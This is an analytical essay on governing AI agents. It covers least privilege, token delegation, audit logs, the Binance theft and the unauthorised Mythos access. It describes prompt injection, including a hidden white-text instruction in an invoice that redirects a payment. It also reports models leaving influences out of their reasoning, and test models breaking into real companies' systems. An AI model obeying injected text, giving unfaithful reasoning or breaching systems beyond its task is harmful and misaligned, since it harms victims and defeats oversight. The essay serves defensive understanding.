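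All of this concerns people who write software. Marcus was addressing companies that mostly use it, whose part is the last step, installing the patch. The best figures for that come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before, according to Hive Security's (2026) summary. They completely fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of such cases, down from 38%. The study covered incidents up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so companies were falling behind before Mythos Preview existed.

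Large software makers are doing better. In an early progress update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Mozilla had also kept up with the flaws found in Firefox. Marcus had predicted that big technology companies would find the acceleration difficult but manageable. But their success makes more work for everyone else, because each patch is another one for a company like the wholesaler to install.

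Marcus is therefore largely right about the bottleneck. The remedies for it are more staff to sort through reports, clear ownership of each system and faster patching, but Stone's four controls would help very little with any of these.

### From the Discord group to a company's agents

Stone's argument depends on what the Discord group did and on its similarity to what could happen at other companies, but the two are less similar than the article suggests.

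Unauthorized people gained access to Mythos Preview by misusing a permission, and used it to build some simple websites. The model stayed in its environment. No agent exceeded its authority, and as far as anyone has reported, the model took no action that its users had not requested. Stone nevertheless writes that the episode shows what happens when "powerful AI operates without proper governance", and that Mythos will not be the last model to "escape its controlled environment".

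The difference affects what a company should do. If the wholesaler's invoice agent pays a swindler, the remedy is to restrict what the agent can do. If a tester guesses how to reach the payroll agent, the agent has done nothing wrong, so the remedy is to restrict who can use it. Most of Stone's advice addresses the first kind of problem, but the evidence concerns the second. The security tests in which Claude models got into real systems would have been a much better example of agents overstepping, but Anthropic disclosed them too late for Stone to use.

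The diagnosis in the first premise is also only partly supported. Bloomberg's account of the contractor fits the failures Stone describes in "vendor access" and "identity controls". No public evidence supports the third failure, in "contractual oversight", because the contract between Anthropic and the unnamed vendor has not been published. The contract may not have covered unreleased models, or it may have forbidden everything the group did, in which case the contractor broke it. Stone could have inferred the failure from the presence of a vendor, but by that reasoning every incident at a supplier would be a failure of contractual oversight.

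Stone could reasonably reply that both of the wholesaler's problems concern who may use what, and who notices when something unusual happens. A permission check works the same way whether the request comes from a person or a program. A company that has never worked out which contractors can reach which models has probably not worked out which agents can reach which databases, since the same people would do both jobs with the same tools. If Anthropic failed to notice two weeks of use by strangers, another company could miss two weeks of odd payments by an agent.

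Agents also make the tester's kind of failure worse. The Discord group gained the use of a model, but someone who gains the use of a company's agent can also reach whatever the agent can, because it acts with its own credentials. A tester who gets to the payroll agent, for example, in effect has a login to the payroll. Stone does not make this point, but it is the strongest link between what happened at Anthropic and an ordinary company's risks.

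Anthropic missed the gap that allowed access to Mythos even though it had just told the world how dangerous the model was. If a company with that much reason to be careful can slip, others probably can too. That makes the case a stronger warning than a leak from a badly configured shared folder, which would show only that permissions need checking. However, the people trying to get in were unusually determined, and few would put the same effort into guessing the address of a wholesaler's invoice agent.

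### Where "one in five" comes from

An incident at one company can't show that most companies share its weaknesses, so Stone's second and third premises need evidence about companies in general. The article gives one figure, that only one in five enterprises has a mature governance model for autonomous agents, but cites no source for it. The figure matches Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), in which 21% of companies reported having such a model.

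In August and September 2025, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people in 24 countries, all of them directors or more senior at organisations that already used AI every day. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business, and they rated their own employers. Deloitte prints the question behind most of its charts but not the one behind this figure, so "mature" may have meant a written policy to one respondent and a tested system to another. Stone describes companies as "holding" a mature model, but the survey can only show that their managers think they do. If managers overrate their companies, the real share is lower, which would help Stone's case.

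A bigger difficulty is that most of these companies had few agents to govern. Only 23% used agents at least moderately, and the other 77% used them minimally or not at all. A company without agents has little need for mature governance. The more important figure is the share of companies that used agents at least moderately but lacked mature governance. It can't be calculated from the 23% and the 21% that had mature governance without knowing how much the two groups overlap. If all the companies with mature governance were among the 23%, only 2% of the sample would have used agents at least moderately without it. If none were, the full 23% would have. So anywhere from about 9% to 100% of the companies using agents at least moderately could have lacked mature governance.

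Deloitte was worried about future use of agents. In the same survey, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, and governance would have to grow more than threefold to keep up. The concern is reasonable, but Deloitte sells advice on governance, and expectations like these often turn out to be too high. The survey is also more than a year old and predates Mythos Preview by seven months.

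### What the breach reports measure

Studies of actual breaches partly avoid the problem of managers grading themselves. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out one every year with IBM's sponsorship. The 2026 edition drew on interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Their incidents occurred between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston Privacy, 2026). Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, so the study cannot show how common breaches are.

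IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) found that roughly one in five of these organisations reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The equivalent figures a year earlier were 13% (ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*) and 97% (IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2025).

The 92% figure means little unless we know how many of the other organisations also lacked controls. IBM reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison. One in five of the 602 organisations, or about 120, had an AI-related breach. Of those, about 110 lacked controls and 10 had them. In the whole sample, about 360 lacked controls and 240 had them. About 31% of the organisations without controls (110 of 360) therefore had an AI-related breach,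 compared with about 4% of those with them (10 of 240).

That is a large difference, and it supports Stone's first control better than anything in the TechRadar piece. But the comparison is valid only if IBM's two figures measure the same thing. An organisation whose AI has just been attacked is more likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", and one that neglects access controls probably neglects other things. IBM also has an interest in the result, since the page presenting these findings advertises its data security products.

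Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says 48% of them involved a third party such as a supplier, a 60% rise that implies a share of about 30% the year before. Software flaws were the entry point in 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon sells security services too, but its sample is far larger than IBM's and does not depend on managers' opinions of their own defences.

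The third-party figure is the best evidence for Stone's claim that vendors are a common weak point, but it covers breaches of every kind and provides little information about AI. Neither Verizon's headline findings nor IBM's count cases in which a company's own agent exceeded its authority, which is the danger that most of Stone's advice addresses.

Verizon's announcement describes its 45% figure for "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved, in two different ways. In the summary at the top, Verizon says unapproved use tripled to 45% of employees. Further down, 45% is the share of employees who frequently use AI tools, with no mention of approval. Only unapproved use would show that companies have lost track of their AI. Deloitte's interviews contain one clearer example, an executive in charge of AI who discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the AI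 tools and models it was running.

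## Limiting what an AI agent can reach

A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so it first needs an inventory of its agents. Then it can apply the first of Stone's four controls, access control and least privilege. Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives a person or program only the permissions its current task needs. Stone wants an agent's permissions to depend on its role and the context, and advises companies to "treat agents like employees". Each agent would have its own identity and just-in-time access, which lasts only as long as the task. The company would also need a way to revoke that access early.

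### One request by the invoice agent

Suppose Maria, a finance clerk at the wholesaler, has the invoice agent process the morning's post. The agent reads an invoice for $1,840 from a packaging supplier and matches it with an order. It now has to enter a draft payment in the accounting system.

Before the agent can do that, it has to prove its identity. When the wholesaler's servers start the agent's harness, they check which program is running and on which machine, then give the harness a digital certificate in the agent's own name. The harness keeps the certificate and never passes it to the model.

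The harness then requests a token from the company's authorisation server, which issues permissions. The request includes the harness's certificate, evidence that Maria started the job, and what the token would be used for. If the company's rules allow the request, the server returns a digitally signed token, so any change to its contents can be detected.

| Content of the token | In this example |
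|---|---|
| Who is acting | The invoice agent |
| On whose behalf | Maria |
| Where the token works | The accounting system |
| What it permits | Creating a draft payment |
| When it expires | 15 minutes after issue |

This is called delegation. Maria has lent the agent a small part of her authority without giving it her password.

The accounting system checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it was issued for accounting. It then looks for an entitlement, a recorded permission for one identity to use one resource, for both the agent and Maria. Maria is allowed to release payments, but the agent has no entitlement to do so and doesn't gain one by working for her. If a warehouse worker started the agent, it couldn't draft payments, because the worker can't. If either entitlement is missing, the system refuses the request, a rule security engineers call "deny by default".

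The agent no longer needs the token once it has created the draft, and the token expires a few minutes later. An administrator who notices something wrong can revoke it sooner, but revocation often doesn't take effect immediately. To save time, many systems verify a token's signature themselves without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. With a 15-minute token, the delay is 15 minutes at most.

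Someone who steals a token can still do a lot in 15 minutes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US government's standards agency, warns that companies often leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie each token to a private key that stays on the agent's machine. Every request then needs a fresh signature made with that key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

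### Roles and circumstances

Somebody has to decide which entitlements the agent gets, and one way is to use a role-based rule, which attaches permissions to a job. The wholesaler might define a "payment preparer" role that can read invoices, orders and the supplier list and create draft payments, and then give that role to the agent. This is easy to manage, but roles tend to grow. An administrator might add a permission for the annual stock-take, and the role might still have it three years later. NIST notes that overly broad roles remain a problem even for companies that have moved to modern access systems.

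A context-aware rule also depends on the circumstances of each request. The accounting system might accept a draft payment from the agent only if it is no more than the matching order and goes to the bank account already on the supplier's record. It would then accept $1,840 for the packaging supplier, but refuse $18,400, or $1,840 to a new account. Rules like this take longer to write, and the accounting system has to be able to apply them.

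### Why a borrowed account breaks the scheme

Giving the agent Maria's username and password, or running it on her computer under her account, would be quicker but would undo most of the protections described above. According to NIST, people have quickly got into the habit of giving agents their own credentials. The accounting system then can't distinguish the agent from Maria, so it can't stop the agent from releasing payments without also stopping her. The agent can read her email and every shared folder she has gained access to over the years. The log records its actions as hers, and to cut it off, the company has to lock her out too.

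Agents also use broad access differently from employees. They work faster, and NIST points out that they may try many routes to a goal, including forgotten credentials they find along the way. Maria may have been able to delete supplier records for six years and never done so without a good reason. An agent trying to clear a "duplicate supplier" error might delete a record in its first week. Stone's comparison with employees is therefore right about identity but misleading about permissions, since an agent should usually have far fewer permissions than the person whose work it does.

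Some agents, especially those that help programmers, need to run on an employee's computer. For these, NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where the agent can run commands without reaching everything else.

### Standards for agent identity

The wholesaler can build all of this from existing standards. The tokens can follow OAuth 2.0, which lets one website use a person's account on another without learning the password. The certificate can follow SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to programs. An addition to OAuth called DPoP ties a token to a private key, and another, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for permission to make one particular payment instead of payments in general.

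Methods are less settled for agents that operate across several systems or pass work to each other. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a tax number, the second agent should receive permission only for that check. A specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the details of the original request along such a chain, so that permissions shrink at each step. WIMSE extends program identities across multiple systems. Both are projects of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. NIST describes WIMSE as still emerging and considers consumers' agents a harder problem, because a shop has no control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from the customers. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials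 for these agents.

Official guidance on how to combine these standards has been slow to arrive. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on how to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk on 10 November that still called the demonstration project "planned". By mid-November the centre had published a summary of the comments but no draft project description, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence",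 the US government's new term for AI.)

For now, companies that deploy agents therefore have to assemble their own access controls. They have little reason to wait, since NIST says they can already use short-lived tokens that work for one narrow purpose.

### Counting permission-hours

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. One permission that is valid for one hour counts as one permission-hour. An agent whose standing account has 40 permissions, valid all day, accumulates 40 × 24 = 960 permission-hours a day. If its work consists of twenty 15-minute tasks a day, each needing the same three permissions, just-in-time access reduces the total to 3 × 20 × 0.25 = 15, which is 64 times smaller. Removing the 37 unneeded permissions reduces the total by a factor of about 13, and limiting the other three to five hours a day reduces it by a further factor of about 5.

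This measures what someone could do after stealing the agent's credentials at a random moment. The thief always gets 40 working permissions with the standing account. With just-in-time access, if tasks run one after another, the thief gets no working permissions 79% of the time and otherwise gets three that expire within 15 minutes.

The count ignores how much harm each permission could do. If permission *i* is valid for *h*ᵢ hours a day, its misuse would cost *d*ᵢ, and misuse is equally likely in any hour, the expected loss is proportional to

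*h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Permission-hours are this sum with every *d* set to 1. Suppose misuse of one of the 40 permissions, the right to release payments, could cost $100,000, and misuse of each of the others would cost $100. Removing only the payment permission lowers the permission-hours from 960 to 936, or 2.5%, but lowers the weighted sum by 96%. The wholesaler should therefore remove that permission first.

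The figure of 15 also depends on the authorisation server issuing tokens only for real tasks. If the agent can get a token whenever it asks for one, someone who has stolen its certificate and private key can too, and the agent in effect has standing access again. The count is no help against an attacker who controls the agent while it works, because the attacker gets a new set of permissions with every task.

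### When the agent misuses a permission it holds

Prompt injection gives an attacker that kind of control. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker could send the wholesaler an invoice and add, in tiny white letters, that the supplier has changed banks and the agent should pay the account below. If the model follows that instruction, the harness requests a token as usual. Every check succeeds because the agent is genuine, Maria did start the job, and the agent has permission to draft payments.

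*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies a second weakness that makes the first worse. By default, agents have full access to all their tools and data at all times, even while an attacker may be in control. Least privilege corrects this weakness but leaves the model as easy to manipulate as before.

AI agents can be very easy to trick. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents built on four models with 100 ordinary requests, each combined with five randomly chosen attacks, for 500 attempts per model. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded when the agent decided what to do one step at a time, and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to do worse, which the paper attributes to their skill at following complicated instructions. The attacks were carefully written, and at least one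 of the models, DeepSeek-V3, was over a year old at the time, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

Several groups have tested whether restricting an agent's tools limits the damage an attacker can do. Many use AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work, such as banking or answering messages, while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. It measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent still completes its task.

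The simplest version of least privilege in AgentDojo is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task will need, and the agent gets only those. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the published results for this filter and three other defences on 76 tasks, all with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The filter let 6.5% of attacks succeed, compared with 40.2% for spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The paper describes the spotlighting result as barely an improvement on no defence.

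The filter did not measurably reduce the agent's useful work. With the filter, the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 67.1% without a defence, a difference well within the margin of error for 76 tasks. A classifier that looks for injected instructions stopped almost as many attacks, letting 7.9% through, but with it the agent completed only 42.1% of its tasks. On these figures, removing tools the agent doesn't need interferes with its work much less than trying to recognise every attack.

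But a filter of this kind can't help when the attack uses the same tool as the task. The invoice agent needs to draft payments, which is also what the swindler wants it to do. *Progent* (2025) makes this criticism of the tool filter, which either blocks a tool or allows every use of it. Progent instead checks each call, including details such as the recipient and the amount. On the ASB benchmark, rules written by hand reduced the attackers' success to zero. Rules written by a language model sometimes failed, mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers thought that a person would also have trouble telling the tools apart without knowing beforehand which to trust.

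*NOMOS* (2026) comes closest to the wholesaler's situation. It turns an organisation's written policy into rules, and a gate checks every tool call against them before the call runs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against an agent built on the open model Gemma and 44.1% of the time against one built on Llama. With the gate, both rates fell to zero.

That zero covers only what the benchmark defines as a successful attack, and the researchers found that injected instructions had still diverted payments to payees the user already knew. An approved supplier could therefore send the wholesaler an invoice with hidden instructions and collect money the wholesaler owed to somebody else. In another test, the Llama agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, so the gate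 let it through.

The hard part is therefore writing the rules. With ordinary software, a developer knows what the program is for and can list what it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a general-purpose agent has no such developer, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. It adds that the available methods need tools with clear definitions, which some agents lack because they operate a computer's screen or browser as a person would. The invoice agent is an easier case because it does the same job every day with a handful of tools, and the finance department already has rules about who may pay whom.

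Whoever writes the rules should assume that the model will sometimes do exactly what an attacker wants. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies this assumption in its test by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have ignored the attack. A company can apply the same assumption without running a test by reviewing each of an agent's permissions and asking what the worst possible instruction could achieve with it. Any harm the permissions still allow needs other protection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* recommends combining least privilege with methods that keep instructions separate from data. A company can also require a person's approval for risky actions.

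### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and on the way they used one of the company's own AI tools. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. (The $8 billion in the title is in Singapore dollars.)

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's report on the theft. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a different engineer had an online interview for a fake job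 and downloaded a coding "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment contained malicious software that Binance's security tools missed.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, which they used to take over the machines of the wallet engineer and a colleague. On the wallet engineer's machine they found a token for deploying containers (packaged programs that run on a company's servers). Nine days later they logged in to the colleague's computer, deployed a container with the credentials stolen from the wallet engineer, and ran a script that started the theft. Five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. One permission used for four minutes is about 0.07 permission-hours, a count that doesn't reflect how powerful the permission was.

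Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He said the rest was familiar, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and "an over-broad deployment permission", and that "none of it required a model". Segal called it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in warning about fake interviews, but his main advice doesn't involve his product. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards.

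Segal's reading fits the known facts, and the incident is a real case of the danger illustrated by the tester who gets into the wholesaler's payroll agent. It is less clear what went wrong inside the tool. The attackers may have tricked the model with injected instructions, or they may have used the tool as the engineer could have, without prompt injection. Either way, a tool opened on one engineer's computer gave them a route to two others, which should not have been possible. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

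The deployment token was at least as important. If the attackers took it on 20 October and it still worked on the 29th, expiring it after 15 minutes would have made it useless by then, although they might have been able to get a new one from the engineer's machine. Tying the token to a key on that machine would also have made it harder to use from the colleague's computer. But limiting what the token allowed would have been more reliable than either measure, because an attacker who controls an engineer's computer can wait for the engineer to get a valid token and use it there.

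Binance also had trouble revoking permissions during the theft. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every unauthorised transfer, and AsiaOne reported that the company had to create new procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack. The last transfer took place almost four hours after the first, though Binance froze about $2.85 billion. Companies therefore need to build and rehearse a way to revoke permissions before they have to use it.

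### Testing the control on the Mythos access

If the vendor environment the Discord group used had denied access by default and required separate permission for each model, it would have refused the group's request, even though the group had guessed the right address and had the contractor's valid credential. The system would have recognised the contractor but found no record that this person was allowed to use Mythos Preview.

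This works only if the entitlement names the model. A rule such as "evaluators may use every model in this environment" is also a permission check, but it would have let the contractor use Mythos Preview as soon as someone made it available there. When each model has its own list of permitted users, a new model's list starts empty, and somebody has to add the evaluators who need access. For a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, that would have been worth the extra work on a busy launch day.

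Underhill recommends just-in-time access for third parties. If the contractor was on the list because of a legitimate assignment to evaluate Mythos Preview, this would at least have limited the group's access to the period of the assignment. Underhill also recommends phishing-resistant logins, but these would have done little to stop a contractor who was entitled to log in. Short-lived tokens alone would not have helped much either, because the contractor could have logged in again and received a new one.

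## Recording what an AI agent did

Access controls limit the harm an agent can do, but it can still do harm within its permissions, and the company may not notice for weeks. Stone's second control, auditability, is meant to let the company find out what happened. It depends on an audit log, a record of who or what took each action, when, and with what permission. Stone recommends that companies record the agent's inputs, the model version, the prompts, "intermediate reasoning artifacts" and the final actions. The list omits the identity behind each request and the permission it used, the two details most likely to have exposed the Discord group.

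### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose the packaging supplier phones the wholesaler about an unpaid $1,840 invoice. According to the accounting system, the money left two weeks ago. The wholesaler had not yet set up the rule that compares the bank account on a draft payment with the one on the supplier's record. An investigator opens the invoice agent's log and finds this entry.

| What the log holds | In this case |
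|---|---|
| Identity | The invoice agent, working for Maria |
| Permission used | Creating a draft payment |
| Model version | The exact release that was running |
| Prompt | The agent's standing instructions and Maria's request to process the morning's post |
| Data read | The invoice, and the supplier's record with an account ending in 4471 |
| Tool call | Create a draft payment of $1,840 to an account ending in 9026 |
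| Result | Draft accepted at 09:14, released by Maria at 16:50 |

The two account numbers differ, so the investigator searches everything the agent read for the one ending in 9026. It is in the invoice, in white letters on a white background, next to an instruction to pay that account, so this was a prompt injection. If the number had been in the supplier's record, that would have meant somebody had altered the record earlier, and the investigator would have checked the accounting system's own log next. If it had been nowhere, that would probably have meant the model made it up.

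The wholesaler can use the other fields to decide what to do next. The agent used a permission it was supposed to have, so its credentials don't need replacing, but the wholesaler needs to add the missing rule about bank accounts. Searching the log for the same account number will show whether the swindler collected on any other invoices.

The harness and the accounting system should write these entries, because the account a model generates when asked later what it did may be wrong. The log should also identify the token the agent used without containing a copy that someone could steal.

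### Making changes to the log detectable

A thief who gets into the wholesaler's systems has an obvious reason to edit the log, and so does an employee who helped. One defence is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, and with a good one, nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same string. The logging system computes a value for each record from that record and the value before it:

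*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

Suppose the log has 2,000 records and the thief changes 9026 to 4471 in record 500. The stored value *h*₅₀₀ no longer matches the record. Because each value feeds into the next, the correct values for all 1,501 records from record 500 to the end would differ from the stored ones. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at record 500.

This catches only a careless thief, because the hash function is public and someone who can write to the log can change record 500 and recompute the remaining values in well under a second. Deleting the last 300 records is even easier, because the 1,700 that remain still form a valid chain. The wholesaler therefore has to send the latest value regularly to a place the thief can't reach, such as its auditor's computers. If it sends one every hour, a chain with any change to records more than an hour old won't match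 the values the auditor holds.

Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. The wholesaler can find some of these by comparing the agent's log with the accounting system's, since a payment that appears in only one of them needs explaining. A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable if somebody checks, but it doesn't prevent them, so it doesn't provide the "immutable logs" that Stone calls for.

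### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

The investigator has worked out what the agent did. Stone also wants a company to be able to reconstruct *why* the agent did it, and the "intermediate reasoning artifacts" are meant to help with this. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. This text looks like an ideal explanation.

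A company may not be able to obtain the model's reasoning, however. Anthropic's developer documentation says that customers never receive Claude's raw chain of thought. They get a summary instead, and on many models the summary is off by default, so the field is empty. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the rest.

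Even a model's full reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

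*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's maker and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though it may also arise because answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, a log that keeps only the agent's final message loses most of these admissions.

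These rates determine how much the investigator can infer when the reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% chance that the white text caused the wrong payment, then finds no mention of it in the reasoning. If the reasoning mentions 90% of real influences and never mentions a false one, the chance that the white text was the cause falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it mentions only 40% of real influences, the chance falls to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 38%.

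The percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test itself is flawed, because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it. The reasoning can also affect what an agent does. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that met injected instructions during simulated banking work. It found that fixing the first part of an agent's reasoning changed what the agent did next, so the decision formed while the agent was writing.

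Reasoning that gives a false account is harder to deal with than reasoning that leaves something out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) looked at tasks in which a model should follow a source document but might override it. In 65.1% of the reasoning texts that a Claude Sonnet model wrote about one class of documents, it argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often overrode the source without mentioning it, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly stayed faithful. A reviewer would find Claude's reasoning responsible and might approve it, because only someone who also has the original instruction can see the problem. This is a good reason to store the prompt with the reasoning.

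Stone also recommends "explainability tooling". *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity and describe it in words or as a list of concepts. An AI agent had to predict, with or without a tool, whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. All three had helped in earlier studies of models deliberately trained to hide something, but companies usually need to understand ordinary behaviour.

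The method that Karvonen and colleagues used to get the right answers is more promising. They changed one thing in the prompt and ran the model 30 times on each version. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 runs, so the names had caused the error. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

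The wholesaler could test the effect of the invoice's white text by running the agent on a test copy of the accounting system, 30 times with the text and 30 times without. If the money goes to the account ending in 9026 only when the text is there, the text is the cause, regardless of the agent's stated reasoning. But the experiment requires the exact invoice, prompt and model version, and the model's supplier must still offer that version. Making such experiments possible is a better reason to keep detailed records than the hope that the model explained its actions.

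### Who keeps the records

A log this detailed is itself a danger. The wholesaler's would contain bank details, prices and staff names, and a law firm's or hospital's would be far more sensitive. One way to reduce the risk is to put only the hash of each document in the chain and keep the document itself elsewhere under stricter access rules. The company can then delete the document when it no longer needs it without breaking the chain. (A bare hash is poor protection for something as short as an account number, because an attacker can try every possible number until one matches.)

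The company that supplies the model may keep records too. Many businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the supplier processes their prompts and outputs but does not store them. Even under these agreements, Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated check flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read the text, and the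 system records each access in a log they cannot alter.

Banks and other regulated businesses objected. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, many accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because a new company holding their data meant notifying customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic's answer, announced at the start of September, was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it divides the work:

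- The customer can keep the activity data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys.
- Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.
- Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate it. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.

Warning the customer works well when credentials are stolen. Someone using a stolen key sends requests that each look ordinary, and the customer is best placed to know, for example, that it has no programmers working at night. Warnings work less well when the customer is the one misusing the AI, because they go to the culprit. Help Net Security also observes that customers now need staff to review the warnings, and that Anthropic has not said how much recent traffic the systems examine. An attacker who spread the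 work over a longer period than the systems cover might escape notice.

The retreat that Willing (2026) described in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was only partial. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the November releases, still lists 30-day retention as the default and describes the new system as arriving in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can have zero data retention for their internal applications. Those customers keep the checks on each incoming request but presumably lose the analysis across stored requests that Anthropic considered necessary in June. In August, OpenAI announced a rival design, Private Safety Processing, which Willing describes as monitoring for safety without retaining prompts and outputs.

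The wholesaler still needs its own log with either design, because its supplier might not complain about the missing $1,840 for two months, and a 30-day record would be gone by then.

### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests, and the case shows that a company can learn a lot from old records but can also go a long time without looking at them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began to review its own tests two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). It had transcripts of 141,006 runs, which included the models' reasoning, their tool calls and the results. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

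In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. One target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

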